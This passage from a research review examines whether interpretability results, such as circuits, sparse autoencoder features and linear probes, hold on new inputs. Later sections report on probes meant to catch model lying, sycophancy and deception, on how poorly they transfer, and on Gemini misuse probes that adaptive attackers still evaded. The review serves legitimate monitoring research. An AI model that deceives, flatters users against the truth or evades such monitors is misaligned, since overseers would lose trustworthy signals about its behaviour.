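### Scoring connections or whole components

These results depend on testing exactly the connections that the search selected, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call edge-level scoring. Many studies use a looser test, source-level scoring. If a circuit contains any connection from a head, this test leaves all of that head's outgoing connections intact, including those the search rejected.

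When the researchers scored the connections common to all five conditions in this looser way, accuracy rose by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest. The test restores connections missing from the circuit, so an incomplete circuit could appear to hold on new inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend treating source-level scores as an upper bound.

### A control with two known mechanisms

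Finding no specialisation means little if the tests could not have detected it, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates whether the model should copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt's contents and answer from a memorised table.

Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablation confirmed that the copying rule depended on the attention heads after the first layer, and the table rule on the MLP layers after it. The researchers then ran their usual analysis on these six models. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

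So the method can detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct. It is less certain that it would detect mechanisms that share more parts in an ordinary language model. The search also makes a single decision about each connection for all token positions, so two conditions that used the same connection at different positions would look alike.

### When a failed transfer means a different mechanism

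In both studies, the overlap between two circuits was a weak guide to whether they transfer. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.54 among pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 among pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 among pairs that failed both ways. Even 0.45 is higher than the overlap between many of the interchangeable copying circuits. Circuits may differ in their connections simply because they use different redundant routes.

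A failed transfer is stronger evidence because it measures what the circuit does on the new inputs. But a circuit can fail to transfer even if the model hasn't switched to a different mechanism. On the prompts that repeated Mary's name, the original circuit failed because it lacked a few connections, while most of its heads kept their roles. It is harder to explain this way why each variant's circuit would fail on the other variant, though each might lack a different part of one larger mechanism. Swapping internal states between the variants, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did between frequency bands, could help settle such cases.

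The studies also changed the inputs in different ways. Replacing common words with rare ones keeps the copying rule and the prompt's layout the same. Asking about the eighth box instead of the first, or adding a third person, may require the model to find information differently. And Bayat Makou and colleagues scored whether the right word ranked first, while Rai and colleagues scored the margin between answers. A circuit can lose part of that margin and still rank the right word first, so some successful transfers in the copying study might have counted as failures under Rai and colleagues' measure.

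### Grammar and discourse

A circuit can also transfer across many changes and then fail on one that looks minor. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) explained most of subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1b with 18 neurons and one attention head. They found the circuit on phrases such as "The key to the cabinet", after which the model should prefer "is" to "are".

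They measured sufficiency by giving the circuit the values it has on "The keys to the cabinet" and recording how far the model's preference moved towards "are", as a share of the change from switching the whole phrase. They measured necessity by replacing the circuit's values with averages and recording the share of the original preference that disappeared.

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
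|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase, as in discovery | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia text | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also held for new subjects and verbs, and when the researchers added an adjective or lengthened the phrase between subject and verb. But when they put an adverb just before the verb, sufficiency fell from 83% to 42%. The model's preference for the right verb was slightly stronger with the adverb, so the circuit failed to explain sentences that the model handled well.

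Yao and colleagues don't present the circuit as complete. It describes one route, and they found that a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. They also built it partly by hand, so the procedure is hard to repeat elsewhere. The Wikipedia result is still encouraging, because those 80 examples were natural text rather than the templates used to find the circuit.

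Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, studied a less tidy subject, the relations between statements. For example, a model should choose "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so" and "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on this kind of choice and found circuits for 13 relations in the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of annotated text. About 200 connections, or 0.2% of the model's total, gave roughly 90% faithfulness.

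They then tested the circuits on three other collections, two of which classify relations under different schemes. With about 200 connections, the circuits nearly matched those found on each new collection. The hardest collection was chat from players of the board game Catan, where 100 connections gave only about 50% faithfulness. The failures included exclamations such as "yay!!!!!" and sentences without a subject, both rare in the original collection.

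These scores are averages over many relations. The researchers had recast all the collections in the same two-choice format, so the result is evidence of transfer between kinds of text, but not between kinds of prompt. Miao and Kan also found a correlation of −0.007 between overlap and transfer across relations in the original collection, although the overlaps varied too little for a strong test. Between two collections that use the same scheme, the correlation was 0.44.

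### Using a circuit to predict the model's mistakes

Researchers have also asked whether a known mechanism can help predict when a model will make mistakes. A mechanism that produces right answers on familiar inputs may not operate on unfamiliar ones, and its absence could be a sign that the model's answer is wrong.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested this with 2,000 sums in 13 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote each sum in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median accuracy was 87.4% for numerals, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

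For each model and format, they used attribution patching to rank the units in the MLP layers and took the top 1% as the circuit. Every prompt had a partner with plus and minus swapped, and they looked for the units that made the model prefer its own answer to one prompt over its answer to the other. Because they compared the model's own answers, they didn't need to know the right ones and could apply the method even where a model was usually wrong.

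The numeral circuit overlapped most with the English circuit, then with the Spanish and then the Italian, and accuracy followed the same order. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with the numeral circuit also did better in English ($r = 0.75$). The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though with only 13 models the Italian correlation could be due to chance.

de Varda and colleagues also applied this idea to individual sums, adding up the estimated effects of the numeral circuit's units on each worded sum. The model almost always got the sum wrong when the total was low. It was right more often when the total was high, but still made many mistakes. This suggests that the model usually needs these units to get a sum right, but that they don't guarantee a right answer.

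In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit measure predicted correctness at least as well as two probes, which are small classifiers trained to do so from the model's internal values. The model's uncertainty about its next token, a simpler signal, did about as well as the circuit measure in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. The circuit measure still added information that the other predictors lacked.

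The method needs a format that the model handles well. Circuits from numeral sums that the models could not solve did not predict success on sums written in words. De Varda and colleagues' results don't conflict with the finding that overlap is a poor guide to transfer. Their method predicts whether the model gets the sum right, while a transfer test measures whether the circuit reproduces the model's output, right or wrong.

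Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, started from a proposed algorithm instead of a set of units. In the name task, one step of the algorithm is to decide whether the answer is the first or the second name. They used distributed alignment search to find where Llama-3-8B-Instruct stores this variable, then tested new prompts with a method they call counterfactual simulation:

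1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the variable's value.
2. Patch that value into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Check whether the outputs change as the algorithm predicts. If the saved value means "first name", each of these prompts should now produce its own first name.

If the outputs are not as expected, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is wrong. Value probing, which takes less compute, trains a classifier to read the variable's value from the model's internal state. When the classifier has low confidence in the value on a new prompt, value probing predicts that the model's answer is wrong.

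Huang and colleagues tested five tasks, each with two changes that made the model less accurate. The table shows three of the tasks, with one change for each. A score of 1 means perfect separation of right and wrong answers, and 0.5 is chance. For methods with several versions, the table shows the best one.

| Task and prompts | Model's confidence | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
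|---|---|---|---|
| Price within a range, original | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Price within a range, lira for dollars | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, original | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names, from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Following an instruction, original | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

The benefit of counterfactual simulation is clearest in the price task. An ordinary probe predicted better on the original prompts, but its performance fell almost to chance when the currency changed. The performance of counterfactual simulation fell much less. It was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings, while value probing was usually weaker.

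The advantage was largest where researchers already understood the algorithm. For questions that mostly test memorised facts, the model's confidence was often competitive. Huang and colleagues also found that a variable can strongly affect the output and still predict mistakes poorly. This was true of some variables in early layers, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

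Counterfactual simulation assumes that correct answers on new inputs come from the same mechanism as before. That assumption could mislead on the prompts that repeat Mary's name, where GPT-2 small often gives the correct answer without using the three-step rule. A warning based on that rule could flag many of those correct answers as wrong.

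## Whether simplified models, features and probes hold on new inputs

Researchers also make claims about what a component represents, for example that a neuron detects song titles or that a direction encodes whether a statement is true. They base these claims on the component's values for a set of inputs, so the claims, like circuits, can fail on other inputs.

### One neuron with several apparent meanings

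BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns a sentence into 768 numbers. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, treated each number as a neuron and tried to work out what it represents. They ran 624,712 sentences from four text collections through the model and read the ten sentences in each collection that gave a neuron its highest values. For neuron 221, three of the collections suggested three different meanings:

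| Collection | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They report an event and begin with its date |
| Novels | A character takes an object out of a pocket or bag |

Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. For 25 neurons chosen at random, annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of random sets. But the pattern usually changed from one collection to another, and each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

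Reading only the top examples produces this illusion for two reasons. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten highest sentences along any direction are often alike. The collections also occupy different regions of the space, so different groups of sentences score highest in each. A direction can therefore seem to mean something different in each collection, just as someone who looked only at the northernmost towns might associate "north" with mountains in Italy and with tropical heat in Australia.

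Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for trends across the whole range of each neuron's values. They divided the sentences into five groups, from lowest value to highest, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common. It did for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs in any one collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some directions have a consistent meaning, but most trends found in one collection don't carry over to all the others.

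*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that the illusion is less likely for neurons that promote one particular next word, and when the top examples come from varied sources. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text.

### Simplifying a network that matches brackets

Researchers can also explain a component by replacing it with a simpler version that people can understand. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such replacements still match the original on new inputs.

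The models are small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, such as "[(){}]", with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The task is to choose the right closing bracket. The model has two layers with one attention head each, and its method resembles an algorithm people had already written for the task. The first head computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second attends to the most recent bracket still open.

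Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions:** they used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the head's queries and keys vary most, and discarded the rest.
- **Clustering:** they replaced each query and key with the nearest of a small number of typical ones.
- **One-hot attention:** they gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, where the original head spreads some of it over others.

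They fitted the first two simplifications to 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention doesn't use any data.

A simplified model that kept only four of the original's 32 dimensions gave the same answer as the original on nearly 100% of new strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On unseen arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Simplifying the model by clustering failed in the same way. On strings nested more than 10 deep, the original gave the right answer about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight dimensions failed on many brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled well.

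These simplified models understate the original's performance because they lose fine detail. The queries and keys encode whether the depth is odd or even, which narrows the search because one bracket in a matching pair is always at an odd position and the other at an even one. The simplified versions keep this odd–even signal but blur the differences between depths, so they tend to attend to a bracket two levels away from the right one. This error may rarely matter on short, familiar strings. The model may also represent greater depths along directions that hardly vary in the training strings, which the simplification discards.

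One-hot attention, by contrast, matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The original head sometimes attends most to the correct bracket but gives the others enough attention to make the model answer wrongly. One-hot attention removes that interference, so someone who described the head as attending only to the correct bracket would expect the model to do better on deep nesting than it does. The name circuit in GPT-2 small had a similar fault on prompts that repeated Mary's name.

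Some of these gaps do not come from a change of distribution. The strings with familiar arrangements had at most 30 brackets, far fewer than the training strings. When Friedman and colleagues drew new strings from the training distribution, nearly all had new arrangements, and the results were almost the same as on the long strings with unseen arrangements. The simplifications therefore failed even on new examples from the distribution they were fitted to, which makes deeper nesting the clearer test of a distribution shift.

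Fitting the simplification to more varied strings might help, especially with clustering. But Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can matter for new inputs and still account for little of the variation, so a method that keeps the largest variations will drop it.

### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger transformers that predict the next character of a Java function. They reduced the dimensions of one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java.

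There was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting. In code that people write, other clues often indicate which bracket comes next, so the model may depend less on exact matching. The gap between languages was largest for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. Cutting one head from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head behaves like an induction head, so a researcher relying on the simplified version would underestimate how well the model copies names in an unfamiliar language.

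All of these models are small. An explanation of a whole circuit would also simplify many heads at once, which could make the errors larger.

### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

In large language models, researchers often look for meaningful directions with a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder. Researchers train a linear probe on labelled examples. Given an internal vector $x$, it computes

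$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $w$ is the learned direction and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that converts $x$ into a longer vector $f$, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from it. In a common version,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

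$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The second term is a regulariser that keeps most entries at zero. Researchers call each entry a feature and hope that it stands for one concept. They often name features by reading the texts that activate them most, which risks the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues described.

If features correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them might rely on the right concept and ignore accidental patterns in its training data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Their off-distribution data came from different collections and included new jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a model into complying. It also included harmless requests that quote harmful text, such as a request to repeat a sentence in capitals.

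The metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on held-out data from the original distribution and 0.999 off-distribution. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. Classifiers using about 20 features did almost perfectly on the original distribution but distinctly worse off-distribution.

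The researchers also trained linear probes on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ to find out what the autoencoder had lost. The table shows how much worse these probes did than probes trained on the original vector.

| Autoencoder | AUROC lost on the original distribution | AUROC lost off-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

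As with the bracket models, the missing information hardly mattered on familiar inputs and mattered much more on new ones.

The features were useful for checking the dataset. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this difference, which had probably helped the linear probe too, before the main comparison. They still concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability and gave research on them a lower priority.

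In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example in language. Sparse autoencoder probes often generalised worse than ordinary linear probes, partly because they used irrelevant features. In two tasks, keeping only the feature whose description best matched the task raised AUROC on the shifted test inputs by 0.024 and 0.052.

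Linear probes don't always generalise as well as they did on harmful requests. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features and linear probes in Gemma 2 could detect whether a question is answerable from the information given. On the dataset used to find them, the best features were about 80% accurate and the linear probe about 90%. On other datasets, the accuracy of both varied widely. Both did well on equations with or without unknown variables, but on questions about celebrities the probe did badly while a few features did fairly well.

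Heindrich and colleagues found that the autoencoder contained good features for the other datasets, but they did not rank highest on the discovery dataset, so the failure was at least partly in the search for features. Combining more of the top features improved accuracy on the original data but not on data from other distributions.

### How training data determines the features

An autoencoder can also lack the feature a researcher needs. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a 2024 forum post, describes this problem in a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier work had found a direction in chat models that controls whether they refuse a request. An autoencoder trained on chats could express this direction with a few interpretable features, but one trained on web text could not. The chat-trained autoencoder's features were also better at making the model refuse or comply. In Smith and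 colleagues' experiment, though, further training on chats closed only about half the gap between autoencoder features and the linear probe.

Even with the same data, different training runs produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. More data seems to help. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders learn to reconstruct a network's internal vectors well from relatively little data, but need much more before separate runs reliably produce the same features. So accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that the features are reproducible.

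A feature's performance on one distribution doesn't guarantee its performance on others, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out. On unfamiliar inputs, a feature may correctly stay inactive when its concept is absent but fail to detect the concept reliably when it is present.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

A probe can fail even when every concept in the new input was in its training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) traces this to networks that store more concepts than they have dimensions. Suppose a network represents three concepts as

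$$(1,0), \qquad (0,1), \qquad (-1,-1),$$

and adds the vectors when several concepts occur together. If every training text contains exactly one concept, a probe that checks whether the first coordinate is above 0.5 detects the first concept perfectly. But a text with the first and third concepts produces $(0,-1)$, and the probe misses the first. If the network had a separate dimension for each concept, one linear probe could detect the first concept in every combination.

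### Probes for truth and deception

Probes for truth could help developers to detect lies, if they worked on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe's AUROC on its own kind was above 0.95, and it transferred well to the other four. But scores fell to about 0.55 on two other tests:

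- **Sycophantic lying:** the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.
- **Inverted expectations:** the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement defies the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

The second test uses an unusual definition of lying, under which a probe that tracked factual truth perfectly would get every label backwards. This may also be why a probe trained on these examples scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance.

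Training a single probe on all the domains restored high scores on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists, and that training on one domain can fail to find it. However, the combined probe was trained on examples from every domain in the test, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind of lie.

Comparing the directions of two probes explained most of the variation in transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the directions, accounted for 56% of the variation in scores. A version that gives more weight to directions along which the test data vary accounted for 98%. But calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new domain, so researchers can't use it to predict poor transfer to a domain they have no labels for.

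The direction that generalises best may not be one the model uses. Adding domain-specific directions to the model's internal state raised its confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while adding the general direction slightly reduced performance. Further training of the model can also affect whether a probe transfers. In a separate comparison, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.62 in the chat version.

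A probe's perfect score can be misleading if two things it might be detecting always occur together. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies probes trained only on contexts where the model gives the answer it was told to give. In that data, a probe can't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer. To tell which one it has learned to detect, researchers need cases where the two differ.

*Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe trained on history scored 1.000 on geography and science. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. Deception probes did much worse in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), where five of them had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.72 on a mixed off-distribution set. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the non-deceptive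 examples, they caught 1.8% to 7.5% of the deceptive ones.

### Probes that hold up better

Some failures are easy to fix. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typos can cause a probe to fail when it reads the model's internal state at a single token. A typo changes the state sharply at that token, but the effect fades within a few tokens, so the probe works again if it reads the state slightly later.

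*Legible Failures* (2026) reports a more general success with probes that detect when a model has mixed up which items in a prompt go together. Each probe was trained once, then tested with new vocabulary, new distracting text and a different amount of interfering material. Under each of these changes, the probe detected errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models, by an average of 0.100. When two changes were combined, the probe still did better in five of the six.

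Google DeepMind has improved probes enough to use them in its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A standard linear probe averages its score over all $n$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j.$$

Suppose 20 tokens score 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.2 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.002 in a prompt of 10,000, so the warning almost disappears. Probes that use attention to weight the tokens had a different problem and raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum:

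$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\,(v_h \cdot y_j).$$

Here $y_j$ is the vector for token $j$ after a small network has processed it, and each $v_h$ is a learned scoring direction. A few harmful tokens now produce the same score however much harmless text surrounds them. The researchers could therefore train on short prompts, which takes much less compute, and still detect attacks in long ones.

The new design fixed the problem with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Every test set differed in distribution from the training and validation data, so these results are good evidence that probes can work under the shifts their designers planned for. But the probes did not substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapted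 their prompts to evade them.

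## Choosing explanations that generalise: sparsity, diverse data and stability

The Gemini probes generalised to new kinds of prompt partly because they were trained on varied data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggested using varied data for hypotheses about paths too, along with a suitable inductive bias and regularisation. In ordinary machine learning, these techniques change which network training produces. When a researcher is explaining a finished network, the network is fixed, so the techniques can change only which of the many possible hypotheses about it the search for an explanation returns.

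### The price of a path

A hypothesis that calls every path important has an AUE of zero on every dataset, but it explains nothing. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) adds a sparsity penalty to its search to rule out this trivial answer. For path patching, such a search would minimise

$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) + \lambda |P|,$$

where $|P|$ is the number of important paths and $\lambda$ is the price of each one.

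The same trade-off applies to whole heads. In GPT-2 small, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a hypothesis by adding attention heads one at a time, starting with those that had the largest effect. Two of the 144 heads recovered 72.8% of the loss, and eight recovered 98.0%. The six extra heads added 25.2 percentage points, an average of 4.2 each. The other 136 could add only 2 more points, an average of about 0.015 each. Given a choice of two, eight or all 144 heads, a search that penalises each head would choose eight if the penalty were between 0.015 and 4.2 points per head, and two if it were somewhat higher. The data don't determine the right penalty, so the researcher has to decide how much error to accept for a shorter explanation.

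Search methods differ in what they add to this formula. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) also rewards a circuit for scoring the right answer above a wrong one by a fixed margin. This could favour circuits that do the task better than the model, as the original name circuit did when Mary's name was repeated. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses a penalty based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It reports that the best faithfulness is hard to reach at very high sparsity.

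### The case for simple explanations

One argument for small circuits is that there are fewer of them, so a small circuit is less likely to fit the data by luck. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. Naming $k$ of them takes

$$b = \log_2 \binom{32491}{k}$$

bits, which is 128 bits for 10 connections and 974 bits for 100. When a search picks the best circuit of a given size on 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is ±0.58 for 100 connections but only ±0.22 for 10. A circuit that takes fewer bits to describe has less room to fit accidents of the sample.

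The minimum description length principle turns this into a general rule. According to *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), the best hypothesis minimises the total number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and then the data given that hypothesis. A real regularity shortens the description of the data by more bits than it takes to state, while an accidental pattern in a few examples usually doesn't.

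That paper is about training networks, but other researchers have applied the principle to explanations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The method looks for simple components, with as few as possible active on any one input. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, up to a small error.

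*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) treats the network's behaviour as the data to be described. The total description length is then the complexity of the explanation plus the length of the corrections for its errors. Because researchers have the network itself and not just noisy measurements of it, Gauderis and colleagues propose setting a minimum level of faithfulness and choosing the least complex explanation that meets it. They also note that faithfulness is relative to a distribution of data, so the choice of explanation still depends on the dataset.

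It is also unclear how to measure simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the number of entities in an explanation, its length in bits and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. In GPT-2 small, for example, an MLP layer and an attention head each count as one component, although the MLP layer has 24 times as many weights.

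Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish an explanation's accuracy on the data available when it was proposed from its "fruitfulness", its success on later data. The counting argument supports simple explanations only when the later data come from the same distribution. To prefer simple explanations on other inputs, a researcher has to assume that the network's mechanism is simple too, which training doesn't guarantee.

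### What a sparsity penalty removes

The toy network $y = u + 4r + (s - t)$ shows how a sparsity penalty can remove a path that matters on other inputs. In its discovery dataset, $r$ is always 0 and $s$ equals $t$, so the path carrying $u$ gives an AUE of 0 by itself. Adding the path carrying $r$ would increase the penalty by $\lambda$ without lowering the AUE, so the search leaves it out for any positive $\lambda$. On the wider distribution, where $r = 1$ on 10% of inputs, leaving out that path raises the AUE to 0.72, so the search would keep it for any $\lambda$ below 0.72. If $r = 1$ on only one input in a thousand, $\lambda$ would have to be below about 0.008.

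A sparsity penalty removes paths that have little effect on the discovery data, including some that matter on other inputs. The paths from the second "Mary" in the name task are an example. Compression can cause a similar problem. Simplified versions of the bracket-matching transformer did worse than the original on more deeply nested brackets.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use a form of sparsity that avoids part of this problem. They split the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 simple pieces, of which only about 10,000 do anything. On average, only 205 pieces matter at any one token. Their sparsity penalty applies to the number of pieces used at each token, so a piece that is idle on one text remains available to explain another.

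Their method also catches cancelling pieces that path patching misses. It counts a set of pieces as unimportant on an input only if removing them in any combination, fully or partly, would leave the output unchanged. When two pieces cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, so the method counts both as important. Path patching misses them because it feeds both the same counterfactual input.

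Bushnaq and colleagues can't test every combination of removals, so they search for the most damaging ones during training. The result only partly meets the requirement, since the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of such a search and 25.3 after 160. They argue that complete robustness to these removals would not necessarily be desirable. Their method would still miss a mechanism that no text in their data activates.

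Even when two circuits are the same size, the one that is more faithful on the tested prompts can do worse on new ones. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that the same search method had found for the same task. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then checked how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on 100 others. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit that was more faithful on the first set did worse on the second.

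Some disagreement is to be expected, because KL divergence compares whole distributions and the second test depends mainly on the top answer. Geng and colleagues made random edits to published circuits and compared the results without changing the input distribution. When the replacement values came from other prompts, choosing the wrong circuit lost 1 to 4 percentage points on average. With zeros as the replacement values on the greater-than task, the loss was 25.5 points, and choosing by faithfulness gave the wrong circuit in 53.4% of pairs. They attribute part of the problem to the replacement values, which put the circuit in conditions that never occur in the full model. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors they had selected.

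### What wider data can expose

Adding inputs on which $r$ varies would expose the missing path in the toy network, and adding inputs on which $s$ and $t$ differ would expose the cancelling pair. In the name task, prompts that repeat Mary's name would have revealed the missing connections. But the extra data must vary in the relevant respect. Another 100,000 sentences from the original 15 templates would contain new names and places, but none would repeat Mary's name.

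The new inputs also have to be common enough to outweigh the penalty. Suppose a path lowers the AUE on questions by 0.3 and has no effect on statements. If questions make up a share $q$ of the data, the path lowers the overall AUE by $0.3q$. If the penalty for including the path is 0.05, the search keeps it only when more than a sixth of the data are questions. A few unusual prompts in a large dataset may therefore not change the result. The researcher could instead judge a hypothesis by its AUE on the kind of input where it does worst. The proportions would then not matter, but the researcher would have to know what the kinds of input are.

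More varied data also make explanations longer. In the extreme, a hypothesis has to include nearly every path as important, and then it explains little. If the number of paths is fixed, a more varied dataset usually leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

A search on varied data can also merge several mechanisms into one circuit. Rai and colleagues found this when they mixed addition with entity binding. Across the task pairs, models and search methods they tested, 88% to 99% of a mixed circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the two single-task circuits.

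Researchers can get some of the benefit by collecting varied data and then dividing it. Rai and colleagues group prompts by which connections matter for each one. Wu and colleagues search each template separately because they found that different templates activate different circuits. But each search then uses less varied data, so researchers still have to test each circuit on the other groups.

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest searching for circuits jointly across several conditions. Their results on copying indicate that the circuits should be combined by keeping the connections most of them share. In the largest model, these connections recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy, while those common to every condition recovered little of it. Requiring every search to agree discards too many connections when a network has redundant routes.

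### Keeping the parts that recur

Méloux and colleagues found that circuits change from sample to sample. This suggests a different preference, for parts that the search finds repeatedly across samples. Statisticians use this idea, called stability selection, to choose variables for a model.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tested whether the scores of connections in a circuit are stable across samples. A score is positive if the connection helps the model do the task and negative if it hinders the model. On the name task in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of connections scored positive in some of ten samples and negative in others. They kept only the connections whose scores reliably had the same sign.

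Recurring connections can make a circuit good at a task without making it a good explanation of the model. The filtered circuits did better at the task in all six combinations of model and task, but in four of them they matched the full model less closely. For Qwen-2.5 on the name task, the distance from the full model rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies the analyst's settings instead of the data. It prunes one graph of a model's computation at several thresholds. Connections kept every time form the core, those kept at least half the time are "contingent", and the rest count as noise. In Gemma-2-2B, the core from nine settings carried about 81% of the estimated influence in the graph. The method shows which connections depend on an arbitrary threshold. But each graph describes a single prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the same core would appear on another.

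### How Certified Circuits works

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, add a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure works with any search method that decides, for each component, whether it belongs to the circuit:

1. Take the discovery dataset, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, and delete each example at random with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
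3. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the experiments) and record how often each component makes it into the circuit.
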